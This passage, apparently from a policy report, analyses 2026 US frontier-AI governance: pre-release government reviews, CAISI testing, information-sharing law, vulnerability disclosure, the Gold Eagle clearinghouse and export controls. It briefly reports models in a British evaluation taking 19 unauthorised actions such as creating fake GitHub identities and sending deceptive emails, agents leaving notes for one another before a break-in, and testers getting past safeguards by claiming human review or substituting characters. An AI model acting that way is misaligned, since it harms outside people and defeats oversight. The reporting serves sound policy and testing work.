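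Early access is also a commercial advantage, and the order contains no criteria for who should get it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the selection against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Liu proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what a partner does, which would at least give a rejected company a standard to cite if it objects.

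### What section 3(c) rules out

Section 3(c) bars reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Section 3 does not require official approval before release, as a licence would, so release stays lawful unless some other law forbids it. A developer breaks no rule in the section if it never submits a model, or if it submits one, hears the NSA's objections and releases it anyway on day 31.

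The protection is limited, because section 3(c) applies only to section 3. In section 5, Trump preserved every power that agencies already hold by statute, so the Commerce Department can still restrict exports and the Pentagon can still cancel contracts. A president can also amend or revoke an executive order at any time. The order gives outsiders no right to sue, so a developer that felt coerced would have to sue under another law.

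### The request to stagger GPT-5.6

In late June 2026, before the 60 days were up, the administration asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model in stages. OpenAI at first limited the model to customers that the administration had approved, according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. OpenAI and the administration both considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5. Quartz (2026) reported that, without a formal structure, each company was improvising its own way of keeping officials informed before a launch.

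Fortune (2026) noted that this was the second time in a month that concern about capabilities had kept a leading developer's best model from general release. Earlier in June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

The restriction on GPT-5.6 lasted about two weeks. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the model debuted on July 9, following its limited release, and that the government worked closely with OpenAI beforehand. Google said on July 21 that it, too, had given the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

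The request to OpenAI went further than section 3 of Trump's order, which has agencies examine a model and help to choose its early users. The section doesn't mention officials asking a developer to keep a finished model from everyone else, but nothing in the order prohibits such a request, and OpenAI agreed to it.

### After the August 1 deadline

On August 3, a White House official said that the framework was complete by the deadline. The official would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The next day, White House staff went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies.

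The White House planned to show the details of its AI framework only to participating companies. Trump had ordered a classified benchmark but not a classified framework, so policymakers and other observers had expected to read the framework. A White House official said that the details being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out that other governments did not know the details either. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology.

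Most of what is public about the framework comes from people briefed at the meetings. They told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. They had seen no clear definition of those capabilities or risks. This description is looser than the order's test, which concerns only cyber capability, and the public accounts do not explain how the two definitions relate.

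Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit model versions as close to release as possible. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limited employee access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes these employees to be the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework restricts a company's internal use of its unreleased model, which the order does not mention.

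The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical values learned in training so that anyone can run and modify a copy. This exemption is odd on safety grounds, because testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. A developer who finds a fault in a closed model can withdraw it, but nobody can recall copies of an open one. The exemption also covers the Chinese companies that most concern US officials, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, although they would have had little reason to join a voluntary American scheme.

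Some American companies that publish their models gain from having fewer obligations. But others told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval. Smaller developers also worried that a few dominant companies were shaping the rules in meetings the rest could not attend.

The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then OpenAI had taken another model through the voluntary process. On September 1, the company announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability on its own scale. At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny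 as AI advances* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the government's review a "productive process". His remark shows that the company was content with the review, but not what the testers found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

### CAISI's separate agreements

The AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported that CAISI had also recently renegotiated the first two. SecureWorld concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part, but Meta was not among the five it named.

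CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models that were not yet public. Developers sometimes supplied versions with reduced safeguards. The ordinary version of a model is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and its refusals can hide what it is able to do. If it refuses to write a working cyberattack, for example, the tester still does not know whether it could have written one. That ability matters because users often find ways around refusals, and someone who stole the model could train it to stop refusing.

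Testers also attack the ordinary version to see how well its safeguards hold. In earlier work with Anthropic, they found that a user could get past the safeguards by claiming that a human had reviewed the request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic fixed both weaknesses.

Testing models without safeguards is also dangerous. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute gave two models internet access and switched off key cyber-safety filters for a set of evaluations. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the software platform GitHub and sent deceptive emails. In response, the institute built new network controls and real-time monitoring. American agencies that test models this way will need containment at least as strong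 as the developers' own, which has failed several times.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, are also harder to evaluate than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can reach the right result and still make a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step. He said there was still no standard process for doing this.

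CAISI cannot require any of these tests, because its parent agency, NIST, does not regulate companies. The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market because Congress requires its approval before sale, but no law gives CAISI similar power over AI models. CAISI also has no permanent legal standing. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in 2025, he presented the change as a move away from regulation "under the guise of national security". The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported in May that officials were not blocking releases, although reviews could influence how and when models reached the public.

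If CAISI found a dangerous capability, it could tell the developer, alert an agency with stronger powers, or publish its findings so that customers and Congress could apply pressure. Publication has become a weaker option. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. The administration had also renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or mute its findings, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

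SecureWorld noted in May that nobody had defined how CAISI's tests would fit with a review created by executive order. A developer could therefore face two sets of government testers asking different questions about the same model.

### When a 30-day review delays a launch

Developers' main practical objection to a review is that it delays releases, which have become more frequent. A tracker cited by R&D World put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in the first part of 2026, down from about 170 days in 2023. OpenAI's dates are broadly consistent with this. It released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Axios described Astra as close to release on September 3, which makes the gap at least 56 days.

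However, reviews will probably happen less often than every 49 days. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that the framework was meant only for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", whereas a tracker of releases may also count smaller updates.

A 30-day review would fill about 60% of a 49-day interval. It would delay the launch only if the developer had less than 30 days of work left when the review started. Suppose a developer has finished training a model and needs 35 more days for its own safety tests and product work. If it gives the government access immediately, the review ends five days before the planned launch. If it waits until only 10 days of work remain, the review ends 20 days after the planned launch.

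Testing by trusted partners can add to the delay. The table assumes that the government uses all 30 days and, in the last column, that partners then test the model for 14 days before its public release. The 14 days are an example, because the order gives no figure for partner testing.

| Company's own work left when the review starts | Delay if the public launch follows the review | Delay if partners test for 14 days first |
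|---|---|---|
| 45 days | None | None |
| 30 days | None | 14 days |
| 10 days | 20 days | 34 days |
| None | 30 days | 44 days |

Sacks had the first two rows in mind when he argued that developers could take part without delaying their launches. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that he said they could run the review alongside their other preparations, and that government lawyers had told him the 30 days were calendar days. An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days, long enough at the 2026 pace that a developer would often have had a second model ready before the review of the first ended.

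Officials prefer to test nearly finished versions, which pushes developers towards the lower rows. The preference is reasonable because an early version may lack some of the final model's abilities or safeguards. But when a model is nearly ready, the company has less work left to do during the review.

Delaying each launch may not reduce the number of launches. If a developer builds its next model while the government reviews the current one, each model arrives up to 30 days late, but the developer still releases one every 49 days. If work on the next model has to wait for the launch, the interval can grow to 79 days, which would mean four or five models a year instead of seven. The reported limits on employees' access could force a company to wait, particularly if its engineers use each new model to help build the next. Fixing a serious problem found in the review could also take longer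 than 30 days, and the order's limit applies only to the government's access.

A review shortly before release also comes too late for some dangers. According to Nolan, OpenAI's researchers traced the July break-in at Hugging Face to early May, when agents in an evaluation of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. A developer can use a model internally for months before offering it to a trusted partner, and section 3 does not provide for access during that time.

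### How voluntary the reviews are

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the framework a "de facto licensing regime". The argument is that the government doesn't need a licensing law if it can punish a refusal in other ways. Officials control export licences and large contracts, and in June they showed they would use export controls to take a model off the market. A developer asked a few weeks later to take part voluntarily has to consider how officials might respond if it declines.

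Lawyers who advise developers see some of the same pressure. Levi and colleagues find no penalty in the order for staying out, but warn that a company that does so might be less able to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. Ropes & Gray expects a voluntary scheme with broad participation to become a standard of care, the level of caution that others expect of a responsible company. If every competitor submits its models, a company that does not could have trouble explaining its decision after an accident.

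Officials have also been unclear about whether they are requesting or requiring cooperation. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that on October 9 the Super Intelligence Force described incident reporting as a national security obligation but named no penalty or means of enforcement. Eight days later, Clayton still described mandatory reporting as under consideration. The administration had separately asked American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release. It had dropped that request by October 11, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, citing the Telegraph.

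The first point in reply is that those other powers are limited. Export controls apply only to exports, and cancelling a government contract hurts only a company that has one. A developer can also sue the government, as Anthropic has done over the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation. Under a licensing law, by contrast, an official could withhold approval, and the developer would have to wait.

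Companies also have their own reasons to take part. They want their models to be safe to sell, and taking part lets them influence how the government defines safety. Ronald Lewis, of the security company Black Duck, told SecureWorld that taking part signals responsibility and stimulates demand for security products. The smaller developers' complaints support this view, because companies rarely ask to join a scheme that only burdens them.

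Other critics think the reviews are too voluntary. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023, says his colleagues recognised even then that pledges would not be enough. He told Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, that the case for government action had since become clearer. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models in public and has co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would create a civilian-led system.

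Thierer's description seems to fit some companies much better than others. A developer with federal contracts and many foreign customers has much more to lose by refusing a review than a small company that publishes its models and sells nothing to the government. The framework does not cover such a small company in any case. The GPT-5.6 episode suggests government pressure but does not prove it, because OpenAI shared the administration's high estimate of the model's capability and might have staggered the release anyway. A developer that turned down a review, released its model on schedule and suffered no retaliation would be much better evidence that the scheme is voluntary, but the reviews reported so far involve companies that agreed to take part.

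Officials could also rely openly on the Defense Production Act, two sections of which are discussed in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Under section 708, the government can arrange formal voluntary agreements among companies and give participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first consult the chairman of the FTC and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. Developers could use such an agreement to decide when they would all hold back a model with certain capabilities. Under section 705, the president could survey developers every quarter about their most capable models, including those used only inside the company. The survey would cover the months before release that section 3 misses. However, officials would get answers to questions rather than a model to test, and the survey could revive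 the legal doubts that surrounded Biden's reporting rule.

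## Sharing secrets, software flaws and threat warnings with developers

Voluntary testing is of little use unless officials and developers can tell each other what they know. Officials have secret information about foreign spies, nuclear weapons and weaknesses in government networks, and they are allowed to share most of it only with people who hold security clearances. Developers know how their models behave and which software flaws the models have found. They also have reason to be careful about sharing it, because a report to the government can expose a trade secret or help someone sue them.

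### Classification and clearances

Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama issued in 2009, governs most classified information. Under the order, officials may classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it. To read classified information, a person needs a clearance at the right level, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning their work requires that particular information.

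Before a developer's employees can get clearances, an agency has to sponsor the company and investigators have to vet each one. The company also needs approved rooms and computers to store anything secret. The government normally clears only US citizens, but AI companies recruit from all over the world, so some of the researchers best able to interpret a warning are unlikely to see it.

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message suggesting that a foreign intelligence service has recruited someone on a developer's data centre team. If officials tell the company, they may reveal that they can read the foreign service's messages. If they tell only the company's one executive with a security clearance, she may not be able to tell her engineers why they should cut off a colleague's access. Officials can write a version of the warning that leaves out the source, but the company then has less reason to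 believe it.

Developers don't need security clearances to read public warnings. On September 8, 2026, the NSA (2026), the FBI and CISA warned that companies based in China were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. Any developer could read the advisory, including small ones with no cleared staff. The Chinese companies could read it too, so officials have a reason to leave out details that would show how they detected the campaigns.

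### Nuclear weapons data

A stricter law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, applies to nuclear weapons. It governs a category called Restricted Data, which Congress created in 1946. The category covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy. This information is secret from the moment someone creates it, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this "born secret". Unlike ordinary classification, it doesn't require the government to own the information or mark it as classified first.

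Courts have barely tested how broadly the rule applies. In 1979, a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author said he had relied on public sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule can bind a private citizen who works from public facts.

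AI raises the same question, because a capable model might combine public facts into a weapon design that nobody has published. A good test of that ability needs questions about the hard parts of weapon design and an answer key. Both could be Restricted Data, in which case only people with the right clearance, normally the Energy Department's Q clearance, could write the test, read the model's answers or mark them. A developer's safety team could break the law by building a realistic test without the government's help.

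The Energy Department and Anthropic found a partial solution. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge in 2024. Its specialists could question a model in a classified setting and judge the answers themselves. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and worrying ones.

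To build the classifier, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. The list drew on secret expertise, but staff without security clearances could use it. The partners then tested the classifier on artificial conversations, so the NNSA did not have to read messages from Anthropic's customers. Anthropic reported accuracy of about 96% in preliminary tests and began using the classifier on real traffic.

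That figure is encouraging but is weak evidence of how well the classifier catches a determined weapons builder. Real requests of that kind are very rare, and the people making them have reason to disguise them. Anthropic also has to trust the list, because checking whether it misses something important would require the secret knowledge behind it. Still, the method gives developers a usable safeguard without revealing the secrets, and the NNSA could offer the same list to other companies.

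### What a developer risks by reporting

Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but an exemption protects trade secrets and confidential business information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court read the exemption broadly enough to cover information that a company customarily keeps private. A separate criminal law punishes federal employees who leak trade secrets. These protections are fairly strong against journalists and competitors but weaker against other parts of the government. A company that tells one agency about a serious failure may worry that the FTC or the Justice Department will hear of it, or that an injured customer will use the report in court.

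The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks for "cyber threat indicators", such as a newly found software flaw or the signs of a particular attack. It protects companies from lawsuits for monitoring their own systems for threats and for sharing these indicators. It also exempts shared indicators from public-records requests, preserves their trade secret protection and limits how regulators can use them. To be protected from lawsuits when sharing with the government, a company generally has to send the indicators through a system run by the Department of Homeland Security.

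The Act fits some AI dangers better than others. A developer whose model finds a flaw in a web browser can report the flaw as a cyber threat indicator. But the Act probably doesn't cover a report that a model hid its reasoning during an internal test or showed unexpected skill in chemistry, because neither is information about a cyber threat.

The Act has also become unreliable. It was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress has since kept it going with short extensions. It lapsed during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*) and has lapsed once more since then, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The latest extension, in a stopgap funding bill, lasts until December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends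 key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

In early December, the Act was still in force but due to expire within days. Section 1706 of the defence policy bill passed by the House would extend it to 2035 and add definitions for AI. On November 1, 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep that section in the final bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has insisted that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)). On December 3, the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, took a first procedural step towards a package that could combine government funding with the defence bill. The two parties were still arguing over the defence bill, including whether to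 cut off money for the war with Iran, according to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* (2026).

A lapse would not make sharing illegal, and the Act would still protect information that companies had shared while it was in force. But company lawyers would have to consider each new report without the Act's protections, which takes time that defenders may not have.

Congress has made reporting mandatory for some other incidents. Under a 2022 law, CISA is completing a rule that will require many companies in critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. The duty falls on the company that suffers the incident, so if a developer's AI agents broke into another company, the victim would have to report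 the break-in, but the developer might not unless its own systems were also compromised.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

When officials learn of a software flaw that its maker doesn't know about, they can tell the maker, who can then fix it for everyone, or they can keep quiet so that the NSA, the CIA or the military can use it to break into foreign computers. Keeping the flaw secret leaves American users exposed to anyone else who finds it.

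The government decides whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that finds or acquires a new flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends disclosing or keeping it. The secretariat notifies the other agencies, which have five business days to respond. If any of them objects, the agencies try to reach agreement, and a board with members from the intelligence, military, economic and law enforcement agencies can settle the matter by majority vote. The board weighs how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how useful the flaw is for spying, and what would happen to American companies if the government's secret use of it came out. Each year, the board reviews the flaws it has kept secret.

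The process has always had gaps. An agency may have bought a flaw under a contract that forbids disclosure, and the charter allows for such agreements. Agencies can also do something between disclosing and withholding a flaw, such as telling users how to protect themselves without revealing it.

Powerful AI models could also find more flaws than the process can handle. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal year 2023. That figure excludes flaws the government kept secret, but it suggests the process was built for dozens or hundreds of cases. Claude Mythos alone had flagged more than 10,000 serious flaws for its users. If agencies found that many with a model of their own and the board discussed each for ten minutes, the meetings would take almost 1,700 hours, or about 42 working weeks.

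AI also weakens the argument for keeping a flaw secret, because the flaw is useful only until somebody else finds it, and AI can help rivals find it sooner. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw in any month. The chance that it finds the flaw within a year is about 22%. If an AI model raises the monthly chance to 15%, the chance over a year rises to about 86%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an annual review may be too slow once several countries have strong models.

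Disclosing everything would not solve the problem either. Much of the world's software depends on small teams or volunteers, who could not fix many flaws at once. Attackers can also study a patch to learn what it repaired, then attack computers that haven't installed it. Officials would still have to decide which flaws to report first, and a spy agency could reasonably disagree with a hospital regulator about the order.

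### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The flaws that Mythos found for private companies did not have to go through this process, because the government had not found them. Anthropic decided who could use the model, and in April 2026 it offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. The project covered the partners' own software and software that many others rely on.

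RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, traces developers' practice of holding models back to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use it for disinformation. Glasswing applied the practice to a danger that defenders could reduce by patching their software.

The drawback is that a private company chose who would be protected first. Large technology companies got early access, while a small utility had to wait for them to fix the products it uses. RUSI's commentary asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and how someone denied access can appeal. It adds that security researchers often don't understand what kind of access developers have given them. Foreign governments had similar complaints. Anthropic widened access to Mythos on June 2, partly to repair relations with European organisations.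 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the same day, and its offer of early access for the US government did little to reassure them.

RUSI's commentary also warns that attention to the newest models can distract from ordinary weaknesses, such as poor login controls. The warning is fair, since many break-ins don't involve undiscovered flaws. But it doesn't count against Glasswing, because organisations can improve login controls and patch newly found flaws at the same time.

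Mythos has reportedly also found flaws in classified government systems. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the details of a weakness in a classified network are normally classified too. Classification can also keep a developer's researchers from learning that their model did something alarming when government staff ran it on a classified network. Researchers without security clearances may never see the results, even though they are the people who could change the model.

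### Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse

Trump responded to the flood of new flaws with the clearinghouse led by Treasury. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 directs it to stop organisations from scanning the same software twice, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which patches should come first. The order set a 30-day deadline, but the White House launched the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on July 14, 12 days late.

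Gold Eagle needs three groups to cooperate, as Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* explains. AI companies, or others using their models, search for flaws; software companies write the patches; and banks, utilities and other operators install them. According to Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, a senior official told reporters that engineers from government and industry would sort and fix the flaws together. The official would not name the companies involved.

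Gold Eagle cannot require anyone to fix a flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not said which agency would run it daily, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would work with CISA's existing programmes. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises overblown, but accepted that the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first. According to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, participants also depend on the 2015 Act for much of their legal protection. A lapse in December would therefore weaken that protection within five months of the clearinghouse's launch.

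CISA has more authority over the government's own computers. On June 10, it issued a binding directive that makes civilian agencies rely less on fixed severity scores when deciding which flaws to fix first. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* calls this the clearest enforceable step for civilian agencies to follow the June order.

The order's most awkward omission may be the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The NSA advises on the clearinghouse but also breaks into foreign computers, so a developer that hands over a list of unpatched flaws will want to know whether the NSA may use them before the patches are ready. Mondaq's list of open questions includes how long findings will stay within the programme and whether software companies may warn their own customers. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days before they publish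 a flaw. If Gold Eagle adopted a similar firm limit and barred intelligence use in the meantime, companies would have less reason to withhold flaws. The NSA would lose some opportunities to spy, though the patches would probably have ended those anyway.

### The warning about cryptography

In late 2026, developers gave the government a more sensitive kind of discovery, this time about cryptography. Cryptography uses mathematical problems to scramble information so that only someone with the right key can read it, and nearly every bank, website and military network depends on it. A software company can usually fix a coding error with a patch, but replacing a weak cryptographic method can take years because engineers have to find every device that uses it.

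On December 2, the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies had examined the findings with the companies and concluded that they posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

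The NSA sounded more worried in separate advice the same day. It called the discoveries, together with the prospect of quantum computers, a significant threat, and told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to "post-quantum" cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks from both ordinary and quantum computers. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the steps, which include inventorying the cryptographic methods each system depends on.

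Two days before the announcement, Anthropic had published a theoretical way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind two of the American post-quantum standards, after showing the work to outside cryptographers and the government. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that it was unclear whether the agencies were referring to this research. The agencies mentioned several companies. The NSA left its advice on those two standards unchanged, and Anthropic had stressed that the result had no practical consequences for current security systems.

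The partial disclosure caused confusion. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" important but couldn't yet give all the details. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports experts saying that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still upgrade quickly. The next day, the Super Intelligence Force met companies that had signed the White House Accord, and both sides repeated that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to CNA.

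Officials had a good reason to hold back details, because naming the weak systems would have shown criminals where to look before anyone could replace them. They also had a reason to speak early. Foreign spies already collect encrypted messages that they hope to read later, so a message that must stay secret for ten years needs strong protection now. But an early warning without details told a bank's security chief that something was wrong, not whether her own systems were affected. The advice to upgrade was useful either way, because agencies already had deadlines in 2030 and 2031 to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods.

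The episode also shows that voluntary disclosure can work. AI companies told the government about findings that would have been valuable to its enemies. Eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then publicly backed the official advice. But the AI companies lost little by coming forward. Warning about weak cryptography makes a company look responsible, while reporting that its own model broke into a hospital could lead to an investigation.

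### Protecting the models from thieves

Developers now have to guard these discoveries as well as their models. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that thieves could steal any code-breaking method an AI company finds. The main target is still a model's weights, or learned values, because someone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards.

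A company can distil a model without entering the developer's network, by opening customer accounts and asking the model millions of questions. Locked server rooms don't stop this, so the developer has to spot suspicious accounts. Competitors and the government can help by telling it which names and payment methods the group behind them has used elsewhere.

NSPM-11 assigns the work with developers on these threats to the AI Security Center, which the NSA set up in 2023. The NSA suits this work because it watches the foreign services most likely to attempt a theft. But as a foreign intelligence agency, it faces legal limits on what it can do inside the United States. It may not target Americans' communications for intelligence without a court order, and it has no general power to monitor a private company's network. If a developer suspects an employee of spying, the FBI investigates. The NSA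 can advise the company, pass on warnings and examine data that the company chooses to share.

One of the NSA's main sources of foreign intelligence is in legal doubt. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the agency collect the communications of foreigners abroad, which sometimes picks up Americans' messages too. The section expired in June 2026. Existing court orders allow collection to continue until March 17, 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Clayton told Congress that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but that communications companies might stop complying if Congress waited too long. If collection fell, developers could receive fewer warnings.

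Partnerships of this kind help only the companies that join them. RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares this voluntary approach with three stricter ones, based on a study of seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It rates each approach on how much security it would achieve, how likely companies would be to comply, and how much it would burden industry.

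| Approach | How it would work | Security | Compliance | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress creates a regulator that can inspect high-risk developers, test their defences and suspend their operations | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Only developers that meet security standards can sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | An industry body sets rules, arranges audits and can withdraw a certificate | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
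| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own security and can ask for intelligence, staff vetting and test attacks | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on case studies and interviews, and nobody has tried the stricter models on frontier developers. But the reasoning behind the ratings is sound. A company pays the full cost of better security, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on others, so it will tend to spend too little on security. Mitch and colleagues say only the first approach defends against foreign governments. They also warn that strict rules could burden small companies and slow innovation.

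The NSPM-11 partnerships belong in the table's last row. The administration could move to the second approach without Congress by writing security standards into federal purchasing rules. The standards would apply to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as long as they wanted to sell to the government, but a developer with no federal customers could still leave its model weights poorly guarded.

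## Export controls as a way to stop a release

Export controls are mandatory for AI developers, unlike security partnerships and federal contracts, which they can turn down. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which sensitive American technology needs a licence before it goes to foreigners. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules can face up to 20 years in prison. Officials had applied this power to AI mainly by restricting chips. In June 2026 they applied it to two finished models, and Anthropic took both offline for all customers worldwide.

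### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security carries out the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Sending a controlled item out of the United States is an export, whether it travels by ship or over the internet. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

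An export can also take place entirely inside the United States. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen in California, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or permanent residents. But if a Canadian engineer on a work visa opens a file of controlled model weights at her desk in San Francisco, her employer has exported the weights to Canada.

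Section 734.7 excludes published information from the regulations, meaning material that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. This would probably cover a model whose weights anyone may download. With a hosted model such as Claude, customers receive only answers, while the weights stay on servers the company controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the exclusion a plausible defence for Anthropic. The defence seems weak, because the public could use the model but never received a copy.

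Biden's officials wrote a specific rule for weights in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It put closed models on the control list once their training used about 10^26 computing operations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that the rule left out published models and closed models less powerful than the best published ones. Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would withdraw the rule, and they did not enforce it. As a result, developers in June 2026 had no working public standard for when a model needed a licence.

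### How one letter binds one company

Commerce can still impose a licence requirement privately, by sending a company an "is-informed" letter saying that a particular export now needs a licence. It does not have to publish a rule or invite comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Those letters usually concerned specific buyers that officials linked to weapons work, and public restrictions often followed.

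The regulations tie these letters to particular dangers. For Anthropic's models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited section 744.22, which covers military-intelligence uses and users in specified countries, including China and Russia. He also cited the Act's provision for interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

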